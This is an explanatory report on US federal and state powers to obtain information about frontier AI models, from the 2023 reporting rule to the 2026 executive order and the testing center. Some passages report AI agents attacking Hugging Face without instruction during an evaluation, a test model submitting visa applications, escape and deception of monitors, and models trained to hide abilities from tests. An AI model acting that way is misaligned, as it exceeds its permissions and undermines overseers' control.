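Under the White House order, developers had to report their training plans, who held the models' weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report safety test results. Until NIST published its testing guidance, this meant the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help people outside governments obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

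The Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a rule that would have required them to report regularly (Federal Register, 2024).

1. Every quarter, a developer would email BIS if it was conducting a training run above a certain size or planned to start one within six months.
2. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
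3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.
4. A company with no more large training runs would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop writing.

BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours of work a year in total. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one employee's time.

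These reports would have informed the government of developers' plans, but they would have been too slow to warn it of an emergency. If an agent had escaped during training in late July, the developer's next notification would have been due on October 15, and its answers to BIS's questions probably in mid-November. The rule gave BIS no power to order a test, require a safeguard or delay a release. BIS also had to keep the answers confidential unless the president decided that secrecy harmed the national defense.

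### Counting to 10^26

The order set the threshold for reporting a model at 10^26 training operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

A developer can estimate the number before training starts. Language models learn from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter (the adjustable numbers in the model), a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore:

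operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens. Only active parameters count because many large models use just some of their parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, training takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is above the 10^26 threshold, so the developer would have had to report the model. With 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^25 and the developer would not have had to report it, although the two models would probably have had very similar abilities.

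The order's separate threshold for computing clusters was 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, would train the larger model in about five weeks.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds. Their main problem is that the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the threshold, yet V3 competed with leading American models. An American developer using the same methods would not have had to report the model.

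A developer can also use distillation to give a small model some of a larger one's abilities. After training, the developer can improve a model without adding to the training total by connecting it to software tools or letting it use more computing time on each problem. The proposed definition of training included later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But the threshold applied to a "training run", and it was unclear whether several smaller runs on the same model would be counted together.

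Still, the threshold had advantages. A company could tell that it had to report without first proving that its model was dangerous, no small business could reach the threshold by accident, and BIS could update the number. A computing threshold works better for choosing who must report than for deciding which models are safe.

### Legal objections and revocation

Critics of the order, including Republicans in Congress, argued that Biden was stretching a law about defense production to regulate a civilian technology. The survey power covers information needed to administer the Defense Production Act, and it was doubtful that this included ongoing reports on AI safety. Industry studies normally end, but these reports would have continued for as long as a company kept training large models. The Supreme Court had also become reluctant to find major new powers in old statutes.

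BIS answered that manufacturers of military equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know whether the best models would be available, reliable and hard to sabotage. It said the government also had to prepare the defense industry for enemies who used such models to develop weapons.

This argument is fairly strong for questions about computing capacity and the security of weights, because the act explicitly allows regulations and industry studies. It is weaker for tests of whether a model can help a terrorist grow a virus, because those tests mainly concern what a stranger might do with the model, and only indirectly what American industry can supply to the military.

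No court settled the matter. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was still a proposed rule in the copy that the policy database AGORA collected in November 2024. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finished the rule.

The revocation removed Commerce's instructions but did not change the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps renewing the survey power, a president can order another AI survey without a new law. The same power might even support the Super Intelligence Force's October 2026 demand that developers report incidents, although it would face the same objections as before.

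### Five other powers

Several other parts of the government can demand information from developers, but each power has a different purpose.

| Power | Who holds it | What it can compel | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce, through BIS | License applications and records when chips, software or technical data go to foreigners | Reports on a model that only Americans use |
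| Emergency economic powers | The president, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat | Reports on dealings with foreigners | Reports on purely domestic activity |
| Information orders | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Written answers and documents about business practices | Access to an unreleased model for government testers |
| Procurement conditions | Any agency that buys AI | Whatever the contract requires, such as test results | Anything from a company that refuses to sell |
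| Subpoenas | Committees of Congress | Documents and testimony | Changes to a model or its release date |

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, again using 10^26 operations as the threshold. A developer that published its weights for anyone to download would not have needed a license. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

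Biden's 2023 order also used emergency economic powers, relying on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required cloud computing companies to tell it when a foreign customer trained a large model, and to collect the same information from foreign resellers. Commerce did not finish the rule before Biden left office.

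The FTC has used compulsory information orders on frontier developers at least twice. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they measured the effects of companion chatbots on children. But the FTC's expertise is in competition and consumer protection, so it would need help to judge a test about pathogens.

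The government can learn more from buying AI than from any of these orders. A Defense Department security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic accepted the vetting because it wanted the government as a customer.

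Congressional committees can ask about anything connected with possible legislation. The majority party usually decides whether to issue a subpoena, and if a company resists, the committee must rely on the Justice Department or file a lawsuit to enforce it. A newer obstacle is that President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress and work with it on them, according to a brief item alongside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. Several leading AI developers are federal contractors, so the White House may see a committee's questions before the companies answer them.

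### Export controls on an Anthropic model

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed temporary export controls, reportedly on Anthropic after the company declined to give the government unrestricted access to a model.

No general law entitled the government to such access. Executive Order 14409, signed the same month, asks developers for up to 30 days of access before release and rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. If the reported reason for the controls is right, Commerce used its power over exports to press for access it could not demand directly.

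A more favorable interpretation is that officials thought a model might be a powerful hacking tool and could not examine it fully. Keeping it from foreign users until they knew more would then be a normal use of export controls. But the effect on other developers could be much the same, because a company with many foreign customers might agree to a "voluntary" test for fear of losing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the June order, by giving officials a role in choosing a model's first users, could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

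### The supply-chain-risk designation

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for Claude prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical way to enforce these limits, so it relied on the contract.

That fall the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

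On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, because a company essential to national security can hardly also be a danger to it.

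Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, the department issued formal notices under two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Anthropic had to challenge the notices in two courts, and it won in one and lost in the other.

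The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the president's directive on March 26. By then, government lawyers were claiming much less than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court, among other things, that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department.

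Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government's whole rationale was in one four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions at issue. The memorandum relied mainly on a fear that Anthropic had secret access to Claude inside military systems, a claim the government had since abandoned. The remaining reason was that officials did not trust a company that criticized them in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process, and violated section 3252. Her ruling permanently blocked the designation under that law but left the department free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk reported.

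The case under section 4713 went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

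On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The designation did not require a bad motive, because the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that the law did not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

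The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because Lin asked mainly why the government had acted, while the majority in Washington asked whether Anthropic's conduct fitted a definition in a different law. The majority also worried about limits that Anthropic could train into Claude before delivery, without needing secret access afterward. But Henderson's objection is serious. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could cover any developer that disagreed with the department about which refusals were acceptable. Anthropic made a broader version of this argument in its request for a rehearing, saying that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

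On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November. In the meantime, the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other agencies may still buy it.

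The designation did not require Anthropic to tell the government anything. Amodei's emails described Claude's capabilities and the ways it could fail, which is the kind of warning a government should want. Lin concluded that the designation punished Anthropic for its public criticism, not for those emails. Even so, cautious developers might now hesitate to tell a powerful customer in writing what their models cannot safely do.

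### Reports that go to the states

California has required safety reports from frontier developers since January 2026. Its law, SB 53, also uses the threshold of 10^26 operations, but counts later training of the same model toward the total. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

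The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law because of the exception for tests.

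New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Reports under Illinois's law also go to state bodies.

Federal officials have no guaranteed access to any of this. The California office may forward an incident report to the federal government but doesn't have to, and it must first consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. Its annual public summaries, which begin in 2027, will be anonymized. The office, a state emergency agency, also lacks the classified intelligence that might show whether a foreign government was behind a theft of model weights.

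California can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. But the Trump administration has concentrated on removing state rules. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force overturned California's law before Congress created a federal reporting duty, federal officials would lose even the reports that California might have chosen to share.

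## The June 2026 executive order and the Commerce Department's testing center

Unlike the state laws, Executive Order 14409, the main federal arrangement of 2026, only invites developers to cooperate. President Trump signed it on June 2, about two months after Anthropic's Mythos announcement. The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and does not mention the Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI.

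### How section 3 works

The full text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is five pages long, and section 3, on frontier models, takes up about one of them. That section gave three officials 60 days to design a process for examining new models: the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the director of CISA). They had to consult several others, including the president's science adviser, the National Cyber Director and the commerce secretary (acting through the director of NIST). The three officials had to ask for Commerce's opinion but did not have to follow it.

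The three officials had to produce a classified method for measuring a model's cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Defense Department. Commerce is not on this shorter list. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both.

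The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer would use it as follows.

1. While a model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it is covered.
2. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include banks and power companies that would use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

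Under the order, the 30 days come immediately before the release to partners, which may be earlier than the public release. Press reports often describe them as coming before public release instead. If a developer planned to give a model to banks on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1, the government's access could begin at the start of September.

A developer can decline at any of these steps. The order sets no penalty for declining and does not specify what happens if testers conclude that a model is dangerous. Section 3 also rules out using the order to create mandatory licenses or permits for new models. All the work depends on money Congress has already provided.

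Londoño feared that officials could turn the order against companies, partly because of the NSA director's discretion, which he called a "dangerous precedent" in an interview with Fortune (2026). A company can't easily contest a decision that depends on a classified threshold. But the decision has little legal effect by itself, because companies don't have to hand over covered models.

### Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws

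Section 2 separately gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, together with any AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to join. He also had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

Suppose a bank, a power company and an AI developer all use AI to scan the same widely used program. They may find the same flaw and each report it to the few people who maintain the program, along with many false alarms. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scans, confirm which flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the patches. Flaws need to be patched quickly because an attacker with a similar model can find them too.

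The Treasury seems an odd choice to lead this work, since CISA already coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. It was probably chosen because it had reacted early. Fortune reports that soon after the Mythos announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms. Protecting banks is close to what Halperin would have called the Treasury's essence.

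That explains the clearinghouse better than it explains the Treasury's role in testing models. An earlier draft of the order gave the Treasury the same role without explaining why, and observers questioned whether the department had the technical expertise, according to PPC Land (2026).

### The draft that Trump refused to sign

The administration had considered stronger measures. At the end of April, the National Cyber Director's office met with technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of the AI that federal, state and local governments use.

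By May the White House had a draft order on frontier models. Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) names four senior officials who worked on it: Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, with AI executives expected at the ceremony, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand.

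Accounts differ on what Commerce would have done under the draft. PPC Land's detailed summary mentions no role for it, but CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that NIST would have helped define which models were covered. Lawfare saw the draft as extending CAISI's existing testing agreements and adding a coordination function.

| | Draft of May 2026 | Order of June 2, 2026 |
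|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who designs the process | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same |
| Who decides which models are covered | NSA director | The same |
| Commerce's role | None in PPC Land's summary, some in CyberScoop's | Gives advice on the process through NIST |
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
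| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out in the same words |

Trump said that the draft could get in the way of America's lead over China. Between the evening before the ceremony and the next morning, he had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, an investor who had been his AI czar and still advised him. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks hated the draft too. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft. Critics argued that a 90-day review could delay products and keep companies from sharing models with allied governments that do their own testing.

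Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks then won a shorter review and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. It also reported that he and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for the sentence ruling out licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and contained that sentence. The largest visible change was that the June order gave 60 fewer days of access than the draft.

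Those days could matter, because testers need time to learn how to get the best performance from a model before they can measure what it can do. A former official told CyberScoop that the companies had done a lot of "hand holding" and explaining in earlier tests, and that the government now felt ready to examine a model alone. If that is true, 30 days may be enough for the NSA to run its own cyber tests. But 30 days leaves little time to fix serious problems before a planned release.

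### Dangers outside the order

Section 3 of the order covers models based only on their cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide an amateur through growing a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The order names neither the Department of Health and Human Services nor the Department of Energy, and assigns nobody to test for biological risk.

This gap may be smaller in practice than on paper. General-purpose models tend to improve at many subjects together, so one capable enough in biology to be dangerous will often cross the cyber threshold as well. The government would then have access to the model and could test it for both kinds of risk. But someone would have to decide to run the biological tests, and a specialized model trained on genetic sequences might never cross the cyber threshold.

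The order also makes nobody responsible for preventing loss of control. A cyber test measures whether a model can break into a network when a tester tells it to, but testers studying loss of control need to know what the model does when nobody has told it to break in. A good cyber test might have revealed that OpenAI's agents had the skill to attack Hugging Face, but it could easily have missed that they would use it on an outside company.

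Testing for this is harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the example of booking a flight in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake it made along the way. There is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world.

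Even a good test of this kind would come late. The government's 30 days begin shortly before release, but the July break-in happened during an evaluation inside OpenAI. Section 4 of the order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI agents to break into computers. That doesn't help much when an agent breaks in without being told to, because prosecutors may find nobody who intended a crime.

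In arguing that government testers should look at more than hacking, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026) that frontier laboratories have good reasons to raise alarms but also "have economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". A government without its own testers has trouble judging whether a laboratory's warning is real or promotional.

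### The unpublished framework

The three officials had until August 1 to finish the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was final but gave no details. The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. The official told Axios that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" everything unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

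The known terms therefore come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites people who attended or heard about the August 4 White House meetings with companies.

- The framework applies only to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights.
- A covered model has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but neither phrase has a clear definition.
- During the 30 days, models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
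- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than one office or agency.
- The White House encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

"National security risks" could include biological weapons, so the framework may be broader than the order behind it. But the order defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities alone, and an agency that wanted to test for something else would need the developer's voluntary cooperation.

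Excluding open models is partly realistic. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Their developers have no reason to seek Washington's approval. That argument doesn't apply to an American company that has not yet published its weights. A review before publication would be most useful in that case, because it would be the last chance to keep a dangerous model from spreading.

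No public list shows who has joined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the August 4 meeting. Attending did not commit any of them to submit a model.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that by August 12 the administration had not named any models likely to be covered or explained when testing would start. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

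The best-documented government reviews took place before the framework existed. The June export controls took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market while the company and the government worked on the models' security. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the July 9 debut of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released to a limited group for two weeks. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

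A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The June controls had already given companies a reason to want that.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country cannot regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to hide or avoid the abilities being measured. De Mooy points out that export rules have long protected such details while setting clear public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key. She suggests a public measure of computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review, with the detailed tests kept classified. Such a measure would have the weaknesses of the 10^26 threshold,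 but developers could check it without asking the NSA.

### From AISI to CAISI

The Trump administration renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Officials said the new name reflected a shift toward innovation and setting standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to make the center permanent, said it kept many of the same functions.

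Under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It was also to examine Chinese models for security flaws, backdoors and the influence of state propaganda, and to work with other agencies and research institutions to keep national security tests up to date. In the fall of 2025, CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones.

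The June 2026 order did not cancel these tasks, so CAISI was still instructed to test for biological risk. But the plan was a policy document that gave the center no money and no power over developers. Kratsios also seemed to favor a narrower role for the center. At a House hearing earlier in 2026, he said it should focus on what NIST is really good at, which he described as developing standards.

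### A difficult 2026

In April 2026 the government hired a new director for CAISI and fired him within days. Around that time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center with him, according to a Reuters story that the broadcaster CNA published in October.

On May 5 the center announced its three new testing agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the deeper testing a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on fast innovation without guardrails. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the center was soon told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on its order. When the order appeared, it did not mention CAISI. Ilona Cohen, a lawyer who served in the Obama administration, said people would ask whether the center's role was "being reduced or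 simply redefined".

The center then lost its replacement director, who resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press. This was apparently Chris Fall, whom NIST had identified as director in the May announcement. The head of NIST became acting director while continuing to run NIST. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports.

The center's budget stayed at $10 million throughout this period. Fiscal year 2026 was the third in a row at that level, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits and office space, that pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. At a hearing in July, the week OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Kratsios agreed that the center could use more resources. He said the people it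 needs can easily earn more at private companies, and he wanted to recruit them for limited "tours of duty" in government. Obernolte thought the center would eventually need closer to $100 million a year.

On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. By October 12, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because of the order.

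According to a report published that day, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with Commerce. Although the center was absent from the June order, CNA describes it as playing a role in the testing framework.

A congressional committee trying to find out who runs the center could now question the acting director, the commerce secretary, Kratsios and Cairncross. It might also ask the Super Intelligence Force.

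### Independence or influence

There is a reasonable case for moving the center closer to the president. A test result is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it, and a small office inside NIST may struggle to get a cabinet secretary's attention. The NSA director must also consult Kratsios and Cairncross, among other officials, on which models are covered, but need not consult Commerce. Their involvement with the center therefore gives its experts a way to influence that decision. Some supporters also expect the change to bring more money.

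Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize the center's decisions and mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to do the work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argued that officials should explain such important decisions in public. He also worried that treating model safety as a national security matter would push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

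Developers also have reason to want the center to be independent. The White House has spent much of 2026 in conflict with Anthropic while taking advice from the head of xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic could suspect revenge if the center reported that one of its models was dangerous, and everyone else could suspect a favor if the center found an xAI model safe. A tester with no stake in those relationships would be easier to believe.

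The evidence so far supports the critics more. In the first six months after Lutnick invited the two White House officials, the center stopped publishing its research, lost a director and didn't appear in the main order on frontier models. Congress had already set the year's $10 million, so the next budget will be a fairer test of whether White House attention brings money. The critics warn that the White House could change the center's findings, but they haven't shown that it has. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing such a change while the center publishes nothing.

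An agency can publish its findings without losing influence. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its place in the government for years after Congress made it publish its safety advisers' reports. A similar rule for CAISSI could let the president see a result first and later require a public summary that omits any details that would help an attacker.

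## White House AI coordinators and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump appointed a new AI czar in October 2026, as the White House prepared to take three senior officials from CAISSI. Presidents have used czars since at least the energy crisis of 1973, usually for problems that involved several departments, none of which could direct the others. Some serve only briefly; President Obama's Ebola czar, appointed in 2014, left after about four months.

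### What a coordinator can and cannot do

A White House coordinator can call a meeting and expect cabinet departments to send senior officials. When two departments disagree, the coordinator can propose a deal and take the dispute to the president if they refuse it. Most departments would rather settle than risk losing in front of the president, so the threat alone often works. The threat stops working once they suspect the president won't back the coordinator.

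Congress gives most legal powers to specific officials, such as the commerce secretary, and gives the money to their departments. A White House coordinator who wants to restrict an export has to persuade that secretary or get the president to order it. Coordinators also can't move money between departments. The next president can abolish the post on the first day unless Congress has written it into law.

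Tom Ridge ran into several of these limits. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush asked Ridge, then governor of Pennsylvania, to run a new Office of Homeland Security in the White House. Ridge had easy access to Bush, but when he proposed merging the agencies that guard the border, the departments that would have lost them objected and the plan stalled. The White House also refused to let him testify to Congress about a homeland security budget of nearly $38 billion, on the grounds that he was a presidential adviser. Bush at first opposed creating a department, but he proposed one in June 2002. Congress passed the law that November, and Ridge became the department's first secretary, which gave him authority over its employees and made him answerable to congressional committees.

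The drug control office shows how much power a statute can give a White House coordinator. Congress created the office in 1988 with a Senate-confirmed director. Departments must show the director their drug budgets before the White House budget office decides on them, and the director can refuse to certify a budget as adequate. In 1997 the director, Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Defense Department's drug budget, asked for $141 million more, and got part of it. Congress declined to give the National Cyber Director a similar budget power. The drug office has survived every change of president since 1989, but that doesn't mean it has succeeded, since overdoses killed more than 100,000 Americans in 2021.

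### Biden's advisers and David Sacks

Several officials coordinated AI policy under President Biden, who had no single AI czar. His 2023 order created a White House AI Council under Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who used it to keep departments to the order's many deadlines. Ben Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, oversaw the 2024 memorandum. The council lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order.

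Trump chose David Sacks, a technology investor, before taking office. Sacks was a "special government employee", a temporary official who can by law work no more than 130 days a year and can usually keep a private job. The Senate did not confirm him. The January 2025 order, in an excerpt published by CustomsMobile, required Sacks, the science adviser and the national security adviser to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's revoked order. Sacks also helped write the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

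According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, Sacks gave up the post in 2026 when his time as a special government employee ran out. He kept much of his influence, and after giving up the title he helped cut the government's testing period in the June order to 30 days. A czar's power comes mainly from the president's trust, which Sacks still had. It is hard for outsiders to hold an informal adviser responsible, because he can change a policy without any official duty to explain the result.

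### Jay Clayton's two jobs

Jay Clayton is the second person to hold the informal title of AI czar. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes him as a long-time Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) during Trump's first term and later led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he also helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice. He became Director of National Intelligence on August 3, 2026, two months before Trump also gave him the AI role, and still holds that office.

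Keeping both jobs gives Clayton several things Sacks never had, including Senate confirmation, a permanent staff and a large say in the intelligence agencies' budgets. But those powers apply only to the intelligence agencies, so he can't use them to direct Commerce's testers or a private developer. Congress created the intelligence post in 2004 largely to coordinate agencies that belong to other departments, so Clayton is a coordinator in both jobs, and either could be a full-time job.

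### The Force and its charter

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes the post, which assigns the group to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protects the interests of all Americans. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group was also to handle the government's contacts with consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure companies and AI developers, and to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. El Cronista noted that the post mentioned no legal authority.

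Trump had said in September that he would model the group on the Space Force. The comparison is limited because Congress created the Space Force by statute and funds it every year.

After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the group demanded incident reports and immediate fixes from AI companies, even though it did not yet have a charter. Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demands a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's leaders warned that delayed notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They adopted the charter at their first official meeting, on October 15.

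The group's 120-day term began with that meeting and ends on February 12, 2027, unless Trump extends it. By the end of the term, the group must give him a report on AI's risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times.

Clayton described the division of work on television the next day, and CNA summarized it.

| Leader | Main job | Task on the Force |
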